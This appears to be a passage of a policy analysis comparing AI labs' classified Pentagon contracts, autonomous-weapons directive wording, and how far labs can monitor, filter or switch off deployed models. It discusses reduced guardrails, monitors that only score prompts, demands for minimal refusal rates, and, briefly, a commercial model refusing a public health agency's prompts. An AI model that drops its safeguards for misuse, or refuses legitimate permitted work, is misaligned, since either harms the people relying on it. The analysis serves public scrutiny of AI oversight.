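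OpenAI's contract also doesn't match the directive's wording. Its clause applies where policy requires human *control*, but the directive requires human *judgment*. If "control" means that a person chooses each target, the directive does not require it for an autonomous weapon, and the clause may apply to almost nothing. OpenAI could reasonably answer that both sides meant the directive's judgment rule, since it is the obvious Pentagon policy on the subject. In that case, the clause would require only the "appropriate" human judgment that the directive already does.

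#### Testing, review and waivers

The directive is stricter about procedure. The military must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, look for unanticipated behavior, and retest after significant changes. A weapon that can't finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended must stop or get further input from an operator.

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. One of the three at the development stage is the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic.

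Several kinds of system do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people;
- similar supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that chose and attacked computer networks on its own. This exclusion matters because language models are already good at hacking.

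The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but the waiver doesn't cover the separate requirements for testing and human judgment. Outsiders have little way of knowing how often the Pentagon uses the review or the waiver. The department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

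The Pentagon may also fail to follow its own policies. The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's ethical principles for AI and its strategy for "responsible AI". *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog on Pentagon AI projects, including some for target recognition. Officials acknowledged that the projects did not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. This is a reason not to treat a reference to "Department policy" as a safeguard in itself, though it doesn't show that anyone broke the directive.

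### Has the Pentagon revised the directive?

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. This puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The stated purpose includes ensuring that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to a *Small Wars Journal* summary (2026).

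By early December, three months after the deadline, no one had publicly reported a revised version. The 2023 text appears to still be in force, although the Pentagon could have finished a new one without announcing it.

Nobody outside the government can yet say whether the update will loosen the rules. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) asked what the Pentagon would do to limit the risks if it sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgment. Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first, and that he had drafted the current version to adapt to new technology.

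The Pentagon plans to use many more such weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programs under one headquarters, and wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

### Does the contract freeze the rules?

Amodei had said the Pentagon's policy on human control was not a "real constraint" because Hegseth could change it on his own. OpenAI said its contract held the Pentagon to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today".

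The published text gives a date for only one of these policies:

| Authority in OpenAI's contract | What it governs | Version specified? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Testing of AI in weapons | Yes, 25 January 2023 |
| "Law, regulation, or Department policy" | Human control of autonomous weapons | No |
| "The same authorities" | Human approval of high-stakes decisions | No |
| National Security Act of 1947, FISA of 1978 | Intelligence work and surveillance | Only the year in the law's name |
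| Fourth Amendment, Executive Order 12333 | Intelligence work | No |
| Pentagon intelligence directives | Foreign intelligence purpose | No, "applicable" |
| Posse Comitatus Act and other laws | Domestic law enforcement | No, other laws only "applicable" |
| Law in general | All uses of the system | No, "applicable" |

The year in each statute's name identifies the law, not a particular version of it. If "FISA Act of 1978" meant the law as it stood in 1978, it would exclude Section 702, which the government relies on today, and neither side is likely to have meant that.

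Because the contract's reference to Directive 3000.09 is dated, OpenAI could insist that the 2023 standard still applies to its model if the Pentagon cuts its testing requirements. But the date may only show which document the parties were looking at. Parties who wanted to freeze the standard would normally add that later amendments do not apply, and the published text contains no such sentence.

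The date also applies only to testing. The sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, and a government lawyer could argue that the parties knew how to specify a version and chose not to. On that reading, a new directive that required less human control would narrow the ban. OpenAI's claim could still be true if an unpublished clause fixes the version of every law and policy the contract cites, but the published clauses don't support the claim.

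An undated reference can also make the limit stricter. NOTUS reported that a Senate defense bill would ban the military from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment" and would put some of the directive's testing rules into law. If Congress passed it, those rules would bind any use of OpenAI's model, but a contract tied to the rules as they stood in February 2026 would not include them. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* called the legislation's prospects uncertain and noted that the House version deferred more to the Pentagon.

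Amodei was right about who can change the policy. Deputy secretaries of defense issued both the 2012 version (Congressional Research Service, 2026) and the 2023 version, and neither needed a vote in Congress. The president ordered a rewrite just over three months after Amodei's memo. But Amodei exaggerated in saying that the policy was no real constraint. It is a weak limit on Hegseth, but until someone changes it, it binds the officers and officials below him who build and use the weapons. A public rewrite also gives senators something to object to.

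He also seems to have overestimated the policy, which The Decoder's account of his memo describes as requiring a human in the loop for firing weapons. The policy has no such requirement, and that is a larger problem for OpenAI than whether the contract freezes the rules. Even if the contract permanently fixed every word of the 2023 directive, the Pentagon could still build and use autonomous weapons that choose their own targets.

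### Twenty seconds per target

Suppose an OpenAI model combines drone video, intercepted messages and maps to produce a ranked list of targets for an air strike. An officer looks at each target for twenty seconds and approves or rejects it, a rate of 180 targets an hour.

This probably breaches none of the published clauses. The officer selects every target, so the weapon is semi-autonomous at most. The directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes systems that identify potential targets, point them out to an operator and help to prioritize them. The model does not direct anything "independently", and a human approves each high-stakes decision. The use also doesn't cross OpenAI's red line, which concerns only autonomous weapons.

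The Pentagon might breach the testing clause if it used the system without rigorous testing, but even that is uncertain. The directive covers weapon systems, and the Pentagon could classify software that only recommends targets as something else. CSIS argues for changing the definition of a weapon system so that the chain of software leading to a strike counts as one in its own right. DefenseScoop reports that Gallego's questions to Hegseth also covered AI targeting recommendations.

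A critic could argue that twenty seconds is too short for an "appropriate" level of human judgment. The directive requires weapons to have displays that help operators make "informed and appropriate decisions", and technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. If the officer sees only a location and a score, those requirements look hard to meet. But the directive sets no minimum time, and the published contract does not explicitly make any of these requirements a condition of using the model.

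If the system instead attacks each target unless the officer objects within twenty seconds, the officer is just as busy, but the weapon is now autonomous because it can strike without anyone's approval. On a plain reading, OpenAI's red line forbids using the model to direct such a weapon, but the clause may not forbid it. If the three senior officials had approved the weapon, the Pentagon could say that its policy does not require human control in this case.

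Anthropic's limit would apply differently to the two versions for another reason. Its ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" did not depend on what Pentagon policy required. An attack that goes ahead unless someone objects would probably violate the ban. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the ban without defining the term, so it is less clear whether it covers a supervised system that shoots down incoming missiles, which is autonomous but need not kill anyone.

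Anthropic's ban also appears to allow the ranking when an officer approves every target. The Decoder reported in March that the military used Claude extensively in Palantir's Maven system during the war with Iran. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, although many officers may have been reviewing targets at once.

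In the early days of that war, the US mistakenly struck a girls' school labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The reports do not establish that an AI model chose the target. But an officer with twenty seconds would be unlikely to notice an outdated label. Anthropic's worry about the reliability of autonomous weapons also applies to a ranked list if the person approving it has no time to catch the mistakes.

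## How do the other labs' Pentagon terms compare?

On paper, Anthropic's original terms set firmer limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons than any other known Pentagon deal with an AI lab. OpenAI's contract has limits that bind the Pentagon but leave wide exceptions. Google's contract, as leaked, has similar-sounding limits that aren't binding. xAI accepted "all lawful use". Outsiders know almost nothing else about its terms, or about those of five other companies that joined the list in May 2026.

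The labs have made two sets of agreements with the Pentagon. In July 2025, four labs signed contracts to develop prototypes. The other agreements set the terms for using the labs' models on classified networks. The quarrel between the labs is about those terms, and the table covers only them.

| Supplier | Permitted uses | Named limits | Who controls the filters? | Can the supplier veto a lawful use? | How outsiders know |
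|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Those its usage policy allowed | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic supplied some; who could change them is not public | Only through its two limits | Court findings |
| OpenAI, February and March 2026 | "All lawful purposes" | Binding but qualified limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions | OpenAI, by its own account | No such right in the published clauses | Partly published |
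| Google, April 2026 | "Any lawful governmental purpose" | Non-binding advice against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | Google, but it must adjust them on request | No, the contract rules it out | Leaked in part |
| xAI, February 2026 | "All lawful use" | None known | Not known | Not known | Press reports |
| Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, May 2026 | "Lawful operational use" | None known | Not known | Not known | Pentagon announcement |

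The evidence is much better for some rows than for others. The Anthropic row relies on the court's description of its policy, which both Anthropic and the government had the chance to dispute. The OpenAI row relies on clauses the company chose to publish, and the Google row on clauses someone else chose to leak. "None known" may mean that a contract has no limits or that nobody has disclosed them.

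### xAI signed first

xAI agreed to the Pentagon's terms before OpenAI did. On 23 February, four days before Anthropic's deadline, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that a defense official had confirmed the agreement. The Pentagon was then threatening to drop Claude, the only model on those systems, so it needed a possible replacement.

Neither xAI nor the Pentagon has published the text of their agreement. In March Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, asked the Pentagon for a copy and for an explanation of how it would protect classified data from leaks and cyberattacks, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). In a letter to Hegseth on 6 July, Warren (2026) was still asking how xAI's terms differed from everyone else's.

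xAI may have negotiated limits and kept quiet about them. But OpenAI and Google both advertised theirs when they came under criticism, and xAI had the same reason to do so. Its silence is therefore some evidence that it has little to advertise.

xAI has also been more willing than its rivals to work directly on weapons. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) described it as the only leading lab bidding in full in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. OpenAI had a limited role, turning spoken commands into digital instructions, and stayed out of drone control and target selection. A bid in a contest reveals what a company is prepared to build, though not what its classified contract allows.

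### What Google agreed to

Google signed its Pentagon deal on 27 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The deal amended an existing contract. Google has not released the text, but The Information, which broke the story, quoted parts of it.

The leaked text allows the Pentagon to use Google's Gemini models for "any lawful governmental purpose". It also names two uses that the system is "not intended for, and should not be used for": mass surveillance within the United States, and autonomous weapons, including the choice of their targets. The sentence ends with the words "without appropriate human oversight and control".

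#### "Should not" and "shall not"

In a contract, "shall not" normally creates a duty. If the Pentagon broke such a promise, Google could claim breach of contract and might be able to end the deal or ask a court for a remedy. "Should not" is only advice, and "not intended for" describes the supplier's intent. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who had found OpenAI's first surveillance clause weak, wrote that Google's wording "imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon", as Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reported.

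Suppose a Pentagon office used Gemini, without human supervision, to profile everyone in an American city from purchased data. If the contract said the Pentagon "shall not" do this, Google could take it to court. But the leaked sentence only makes a recommendation, so Google would have nothing to enforce if the Pentagon's lawyers considered the project lawful.

The sentence may still do a little good. A cautious officer might hesitate before doing something the supplier has advised against in writing, and a court might use the sentence to interpret an ambiguous clause elsewhere in the contract. Google could also point to it in its own defense if something goes wrong.

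Even as advice, the sentence is weaker than it first looks, because the closing words "without appropriate human oversight and control" could apply to mass surveillance as well as weapons. On that reading, Google advises only against *unsupervised* mass surveillance. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center also pointed out that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person approves a strike between a weapon's identifying a target and firing, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

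Google's contract is clearly weaker than OpenAI's on surveillance, since OpenAI's March amendment says the system "shall not be intentionally used" to spy on Americans. The gap is smaller on weapons. OpenAI's clause is binding but applies only where some other rule already requires human control, while Google's sentence covers more, including the choice of targets, but isn't binding. Neither would stop the Pentagon from using a model in an autonomous weapon that Pentagon policy permits.

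#### No veto, and filters that change on request

Google's contract also "does not confer any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Hegseth had pressed almost exactly the same principle on Anthropic in February. In theory Google could still object to an *unlawful* use, but it would first have to find out about the use and then persuade someone that the Pentagon's lawyers were wrong.

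The clause makes the "should not" sentence even harder to rely on. If Google argued that its advice implied some right to object, the Pentagon could reply that the contract expressly denies any right to object to lawful uses. OpenAI's published clauses contain no similar denial, although the unpublished ones might.

The Information also reported that Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Such a term can be reasonable, since a filter designed for the public may block a question about explosives that a bomb-disposal team needs answered, or malware that a military network defender wants to study. But Bullock thought the term appeared to go further and oblige Google to remove any technical safeguard that kept the Pentagon from a lawful purpose. He noted that domestic mass surveillance and autonomous targeting can both be lawful in some circumstances.

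If Bullock is right, Google's technical safeguards can catch mistakes or unauthorized use, but they can't stop a lawful project that the Pentagon has decided to pursue. This is the most important reported difference from OpenAI's deal, since OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack.

However, that phrase comes from OpenAI's description of the deal, and the contract clauses it quoted do not mention the safety stack. The comparison is therefore between OpenAI's account of its own contract and a leak from Google's. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Bullock agreed that Google's terms looked more permissive, but cautioned that OpenAI had released only a small part of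 its contract and that other parts might undermine its assurances.

### Objections from Google's staff

Google employees had been trying to prevent such a deal for two months. In late February, about 250 of them petitioned Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to stop it. In April, more than 600 signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google could not know how the military used a model on a classified network, so refusing was the only way to guarantee that Google would not be involved in serious harm. They were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but wrote that their concerns went "beyond" these (quoted in Quartz, 2026).

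The letter's demand is broader than Anthropic's. Anthropic wanted to keep doing classified work with two exceptions, but the letter's signers objected to secrecy itself. If they were right, better contract wording would not have been enough.

Google signed on the day the letter became public. It did not announce the deal to its staff, who learned of it from news stories shared in group chats, Transformer reported. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, complained of "meaningless weasel words to allow for PR spin", in effect an accusation of safety-washing. In a later vote by Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind, 98% backed a bid to organize, partly to end the military's use of Google's AI, according to Fortune (2026). The vote included only people who had already joined the union, so it doesn't show what staff across the lab think.

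#### Alex Turner's counterproposal

The most detailed criticism came from Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher who had helped organize the petition to Dean. When the deal became public, he wrote that Google had accepted "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". He compared it with OpenAI's deal: "If OpenAI offered a fig leaf, Google said 'imagine we offered a fig leaf.'" He later resigned, and in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) he described what he had tried before leaving.

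In March, using vacation days, he wrote a 25-page alternative with advice from experts in military and surveillance law. The proposal would have banned autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, while allowing uses such as missile defense. A seven-member body would have reviewed contracts, with two seats for Google's cloud business, which sells to the military. The body could have delayed a deal by at most ten days. Google's leaders could have overruled it, but AI staff would have learned of this in a yearly report.

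Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, on 1 April. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff who, by Turner's account, never evaluated it. Senior managers had been telling Turner since March that Google would not accept an "all lawful use" deal, but the company signed one less than four weeks after he wrote to Hassabis.

Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, but he complains that Google could then have walked away, as Anthropic did. He also thinks Google might have formed a common front with Anthropic and OpenAI if it had shown some independence earlier. Some evidence suggests that Google had leverage. Turner quotes a New York Times report from March that Pentagon officials were wary of relying on Google, partly because its researchers, including Dean, had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

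Turner is a credible witness about what happened inside Google, because he quit without taking another job and says he turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. He is less useful as a source on the contract, because he learned of the signing through a chat group. His essay criticizes the terms the press had reported, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

He also criticized colleagues, including Hassabis and Dean, who had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons and then stayed at Google. Dean left several weeks after the essay appeared. Turner added a note welcoming the departure but acknowledged that no public information links it to the Pentagon deal.

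### How Google defended the deal

Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, answered the critics in a memo the day after the signing. According to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*, he wrote that the company had "proudly" worked with defense departments since its earliest days. He argued that staying engaged with governments would help democracies benefit from responsible technology. He said Google's past classified work included cybersecurity, translation for diplomats and healthcare for veterans. He pointed out that governments can already run open-source AI on their own systems for national security.

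These are reasonable arguments for working with the military, and most of Google's critics at other labs also favor doing so. They don't explain why Google accepted terms it could not enforce. The point about open-source AI is the most relevant, since a limit on Gemini matters less if the Pentagon can use a different model with no limits. But the Pentagon wanted Gemini, presumably because it was better than the free alternatives, so Google had some bargaining power.

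Walker also said that Google would support military uses "in line with the approaches of other major AI labs". The comparison is accurate for "all lawful uses", which OpenAI and xAI had accepted, but doubtful for the filters if OpenAI's account of its own deal is true.

Google said publicly that it remained committed to a "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight". The statement closely repeats the contract's non-binding sentence, so unlike OpenAI, which left "intentionally" out of its summary, Google did not make its terms sound stricter than they were. But a reader unaware of the contract's other clauses could easily take "committed" to mean that Google had secured a limit.

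Google sometimes turns down weapons work. It left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review in February, Tom's Hardware reported. The Next Web saw Google as distinguishing between selling general access to its AI and building particular weapons, but doubted that the distinction means much on classified networks. Turner credits the ethics review with real power, but he sees a flaw in applying it to the classified deal, because Google's test is whether the benefits substantially outweigh the harms and the company can't weigh the harms of uses it never hears about.

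Hassabis told staff that Google's AI principles "haven't changed", according to Turner. But in February 2025 he had co-written the post announcing new principles that no longer included Google's promises not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google made those promises in 2018, when employee protests led it to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone video.

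### The companies added in May

Breaking Defense (2026) reported that on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks, and added Oracle a few hours later. The list included OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. The new names were Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says the companies will deploy their technology for "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Level 6 and the more sensitive Impact Level 7, but gives no other terms.

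These companies supply different things. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide much of the computing that models run on, and two of them had worked on classified systems for years. TechSpot reported that Nvidia's agreement centers on its open Nemotron models. Reflection, a startup, also plans to make open models but had not publicly released one by July. Warren asked why the Pentagon had chosen it.

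Some of the questions in the table are less meaningful for open models, because a supplier cannot keep a refusal or a filter in place once a customer has its own copy of the model and can retrain it. The supplier could still write limits into a contract, but it would depend entirely on the customer to follow them.

A person familiar with at least one company's agreement told the Associated Press that it called for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and required the military to use the tools consistently with constitutional rights and civil liberties. AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026) does not name the company, which could be OpenAI or Google. The requirement to respect constitutional rights and civil liberties adds little, because the Constitution already binds the Pentagon.

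Emil Michael said the Pentagon had sought several suppliers after learning that one partner "didn't really want to work with us" on the Pentagon's terms. Having several suppliers weakens the bargaining position of a lab that wants stricter terms, because the Pentagon can use a competitor's model instead.

In her letter, Warren requested the full text of all eight agreements. She also asked whether their terms were identical and whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies something it had refused Anthropic. The answer to the last question would help settle the argument between Amodei and OpenAI over whether Anthropic could have had OpenAI's deal.

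### What The Intercept's documents cover

The best source on the Pentagon's paperwork is the roughly 400 pages that The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit and reported on in September. Most concern the prototype contracts that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, and later changes to them. Only one reflects a classified deal, which OpenAI made on 27 February. The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

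That document helps clarify what kind of legal instrument OpenAI's classified deal is. OpenAI had called it an agreement, a contract and a deal without saying which it was, and Lawfare warned that any analysis would be incomplete without that information. The document shows that OpenAI and the Pentagon added the deal to the 2025 prototype contract. Google did something similar in April when it amended its existing contract.

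#### The prototype contracts of July 2025

The four prototype contracts share much of their language. Each lab agreed to build tools that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The Pentagon could brief the labs on its missions, threats and plans for AI. In return, the labs would brief the Pentagon on how well their models performed and comment on its AI strategy. Their engineers and policy experts would also join Pentagon officials in tabletop exercises, which simulate a crisis to see how people respond.

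The safety work in the contracts is mostly advisory. The labs were to hold "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to warn the Pentagon about dangers from models that did not yet exist, and Google was to lead seminars on responsible AI. These activities are useful, but they don't limit how the Pentagon uses the labs' models.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected even to the forecasts. She said that labs have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products, and that their forecasts so far had offered little evidence and emphasized speculative dangers that suit them. She would prefer independent assessments. The Pentagon has good reason to ask the labs, because they know things about their unreleased models that nobody else does, but relying on them alone would be a problem.

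All four contracts also mention refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI and military conflict at Cambridge, thought this cast doubt on the red lines that Anthropic and OpenAI later announced. The phrase does show that both labs had agreed to work in a field close to one of those red lines. But it is weak evidence that either lab broke a promise, because an autonomous system need not be a weapon, and Amodei had openly offered to help make AI reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

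The Intercept found no section on oversight in the documents for Google or xAI, whereas OpenAI's 27 February document has one, entirely blacked out. The government had not yet released the Google and xAI documents most likely to contain a similar section, so the difference doesn't show that only OpenAI has oversight.

#### "Minimal refusal rates"

Two of the documents indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model that would rarely decline a request. An updated version of the prototype contract, labeled P00003, contains the phrase "minimal refusal rates." A separate page records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded version with the same label. OpenAI and the government both signed that page on 6 February, three weeks before the classified deal.

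OpenAI and the Pentagon both say the document was a draft and that the signed version does not contain the phrase, though the Pentagon's lawyer at first said otherwise. Nate Evans of OpenAI told The Intercept that the company had "never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates.'" Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the real contract.

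There are reasons to doubt this explanation. The Intercept had asked for final, signed contracts and told the Pentagon to leave out drafts. None of the files it received carries a draft label, and the signature page refers to the same version number.

But the signature page shows only that the parties signed a document called P00003. A draft and a final version can have the same number, and offices do send out the wrong file. Evans's denial was also specific, and lying would be risky because the Pentagon could still release the signed text in the lawsuit. OpenAI's account is therefore more likely true than not, but only the signed contract can settle the matter.

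The request shows what the Pentagon wanted, whichever version the parties signed. As with Google's filters, some of that may have been harmless, since an army has little use for a model that won't summarize a battle report because it is violent. But OpenAI counts its model's refusals among the safeguards for its red lines, and a target of as few refusals as possible applies to those refusals too. On 27 February Altman told staff that the government would not force the model to do tasks it refused. If both accounts are accurate, the Pentagon gave up a demand it had made of OpenAI earlier that month, then obtained something similar from Google in April.

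### Did OpenAI have more guardrails than any earlier deal?

OpenAI claimed on 28 February that its agreement had more guardrails than "any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". Google's deal is weak, but it came two months later, so it can't support the claim. Of the earlier deals, outsiders know most about xAI's and Anthropic's.

OpenAI probably had more guardrails than xAI, which seems to have accepted "all lawful use" and little else. But that is a low standard, and nobody has published xAI's contract. Microsoft and Amazon had also worked with the military in classified settings for years, and OpenAI did not say how it could know the terms of every earlier AI deployment.

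The comparison with Anthropic depends on what counts as a guardrail. OpenAI listed three red lines to Anthropic's two, and it also listed cloud-only deployment, its own safety stack and security-cleared staff. By that count, OpenAI may well have had more guardrails. But an Anthropic employee said that Claude Gov also came with classifiers and engineers working alongside the customer, which makes the difference smaller.

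Anthropic's original contract terms forbade more than OpenAI's on both disputed uses, because they applied whether or not the law allowed the use. The clauses OpenAI published on 28 February mostly forbade what the law or Pentagon policy already prohibited. The March amendment narrowed the difference on surveillance, but OpenAI had made its claim before the amendment.

OpenAI would have a better case if it compared itself with Google. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms. Two months later, Google signed a contract with no binding limit on surveillance and, according to the reported terms, less control over its own filters than OpenAI has. Either the Pentagon did not offer Google the same terms, or Google did not insist on them.

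## What does running the model in the cloud let a lab see and stop?

Running a model in the cloud lets a lab watch and interrupt its use only if the lab has access to that cloud. Anthropic's models for the Pentagon ran in a classified cloud, and Anthropic could not read what users asked or turn the models off. OpenAI says its arrangement gives it more control, but neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has published anything that would let an outsider confirm this.

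### How a request travels through a classified cloud

Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarize a week of intercepted messages. On an ordinary commercial service, the request would go over the internet to servers that the lab runs or rents. The lab's software could score the request, block it and keep a copy. Its engineers could install a better filter the same day or close the analyst's account within minutes.

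A request on a classified network goes through similar steps, but other organizations control them:

1. The analyst types the request into a contractor's program, such as one of Palantir's. The program adds the relevant documents and sends everything to the model.
2. The model runs on servers in a cloud built for classified data, separate from the public internet. Amazon supplies these servers for Claude Gov.
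3. A monitoring program may score the request for signs of misuse. The scores, and any saved copy of the request, stay inside the classified system.
4. The answer goes back to the contractor's program, which shows it to the analyst or passes it to other software.

The lab may have no part in this. It trained the model and handed over a copy, perhaps months earlier. The government decides whether the lab's staff can look at the logs afterward.

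The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traces Amazon's role to a 2013 partnership with the intelligence agencies, after which the company built secure computing centers for secret and top secret data. Amazon later invested billions in Anthropic. According to Scientific American, Claude was by public accounts the first large language model working inside classified systems when it became available on a Palantir platform in late 2024.

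Supplying a model through a contractor also puts another company between the lab and the user. The companies whose platforms carried Claude were the ones that agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work. If a military unit broke the policy, Anthropic would probably have to learn of it from a contractor and raise it with that company.

According to press reports summarized by the blogger joohn in *The way we kill now*, an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive about the January raid in Venezuela. Anthropic denied this. If the reports are right, Anthropic had to ask another company how its own model had been used.

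Edge deployment, which puts a copy of the model on the device, leaves a lab with even less control. A drone may have no connection to anyone while flying, and the lab can't update or withdraw the copy unless the military cooperates.

| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified models | A model on a drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose computers? | Anthropic's or its cloud suppliers' | Amazon's | Amazon's, under a deal made in March 2026 | The military's |
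| Can the lab see requests? | Yes, its software can check them in real time | No | Not disclosed | Not during a mission |
| Can the lab change the safeguards? | Yes | It cannot alter a deployed model | Yes, by OpenAI's account | Only if the military installs the change |
| Can the lab switch the model off? | Yes | No | Not disclosed | No |

### What the court found about Claude Gov

The best evidence about any lab's access to a classified deployment is the August order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court described three protections on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes step in, and makes users accept a usage policy.

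Claude Gov had a weaker version of the real-time safeguards. A monitoring program gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not block prompts or change how the model behaved. The program might have helped the Pentagon supervise its own staff, but Anthropic could not see the scores or the prompts.

Anthropic also could not change or shut down a model after delivering it. The court found that a deployed Claude model is static, so it does not learn or change by itself. Anthropic cannot patch it and has to train a new model to replace it. The Pentagon and the cloud providers test the replacement before approving it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its behavior with earlier results and with people's answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback.

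That left the usage policy, which the court called "a purely contractual limit".

These findings rest mainly on sworn statements by two Anthropic executives, and Anthropic had a reason to play down its access. In the March memorandum justifying the supply chain designation, Emil Michael claimed that the company could disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) quotes the response of Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, that Anthropic "has never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working". Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told a federal appeals court in April that it had no visibility into deployed models and no "kill switch".

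The statements are still strong evidence. The government controlled the systems, said it was auditing Anthropic's technology for tampering, and badly needed proof that the company had secret access. It produced none, and by the summer it had stopped defending the claim. The admission was also awkward for Anthropic, which markets itself as the careful lab but had to tell a judge that it couldn't see how its largest government customer was using its product.

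Anthropic still had some influence, because it decided how to train each model before delivery and could decline to supply the next one. The Pentagon could keep using the old model, but that model would soon fall behind its competitors. Refusing to supply a new model therefore gives a lab some leverage over a period of months, but not over an operation already under way.

### Was OpenAI right about its rivals?

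OpenAI wrote in February that other labs had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" and relied primarily on usage policies in national security work. The court's findings largely support the claim about usage policies in Anthropic's case. They also show that Anthropic had reduced its guardrails, but not that it had removed them.

Claude Gov had a looser usage policy than the commercial model and a monitoring program that couldn't intervene. It probably also refused fewer requests. In 2025 the commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the court attributed the refusals to the agency's use of that version instead of a tailored Claude Gov model.

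But Claude Gov kept its safety training. The court said some of the commercial model's protections also existed on Claude Gov, and it described cuts to monitoring and the usage policy but none to the training. Training is the one safeguard that does not depend on the lab's access, because its effects stay in the model wherever it runs. OpenAI's sentence misled anyone who took it to mean that Anthropic had supplied a model without guardrails.

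OpenAI had a stronger case on the two uses at the center of the dispute, mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Training might lead Claude to refuse a blatant request to spy on Americans, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its ban on either use. It depended on the Pentagon and its contractors to keep their word.

Anthropic's Sam McAllister had publicly defended Claude Gov to critics by citing classifiers, which may have been the monitoring program that the court described. If so, McAllister's reply was accurate but left out that Anthropic couldn't see the results.

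OpenAI wrote about "labs" in the plural, but the court's findings cover only Anthropic. Reducing a guardrail is also not necessarily bad. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. A military that uses a model for targeting needs one that will answer such requests, so any lab that supports this work has to relax some guardrails. OpenAI promised not to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance, which leaves it free to remove others.

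### What has OpenAI disclosed about its own controls?

OpenAI's claim to do better than Anthropic depends on whether OpenAI can, in practice, see how the Pentagon uses the model, change the filters, and stop a forbidden use. In February, the company promised to update its own classifiers and to verify independently that nobody crossed its red lines, though the safeguards were still under negotiation.

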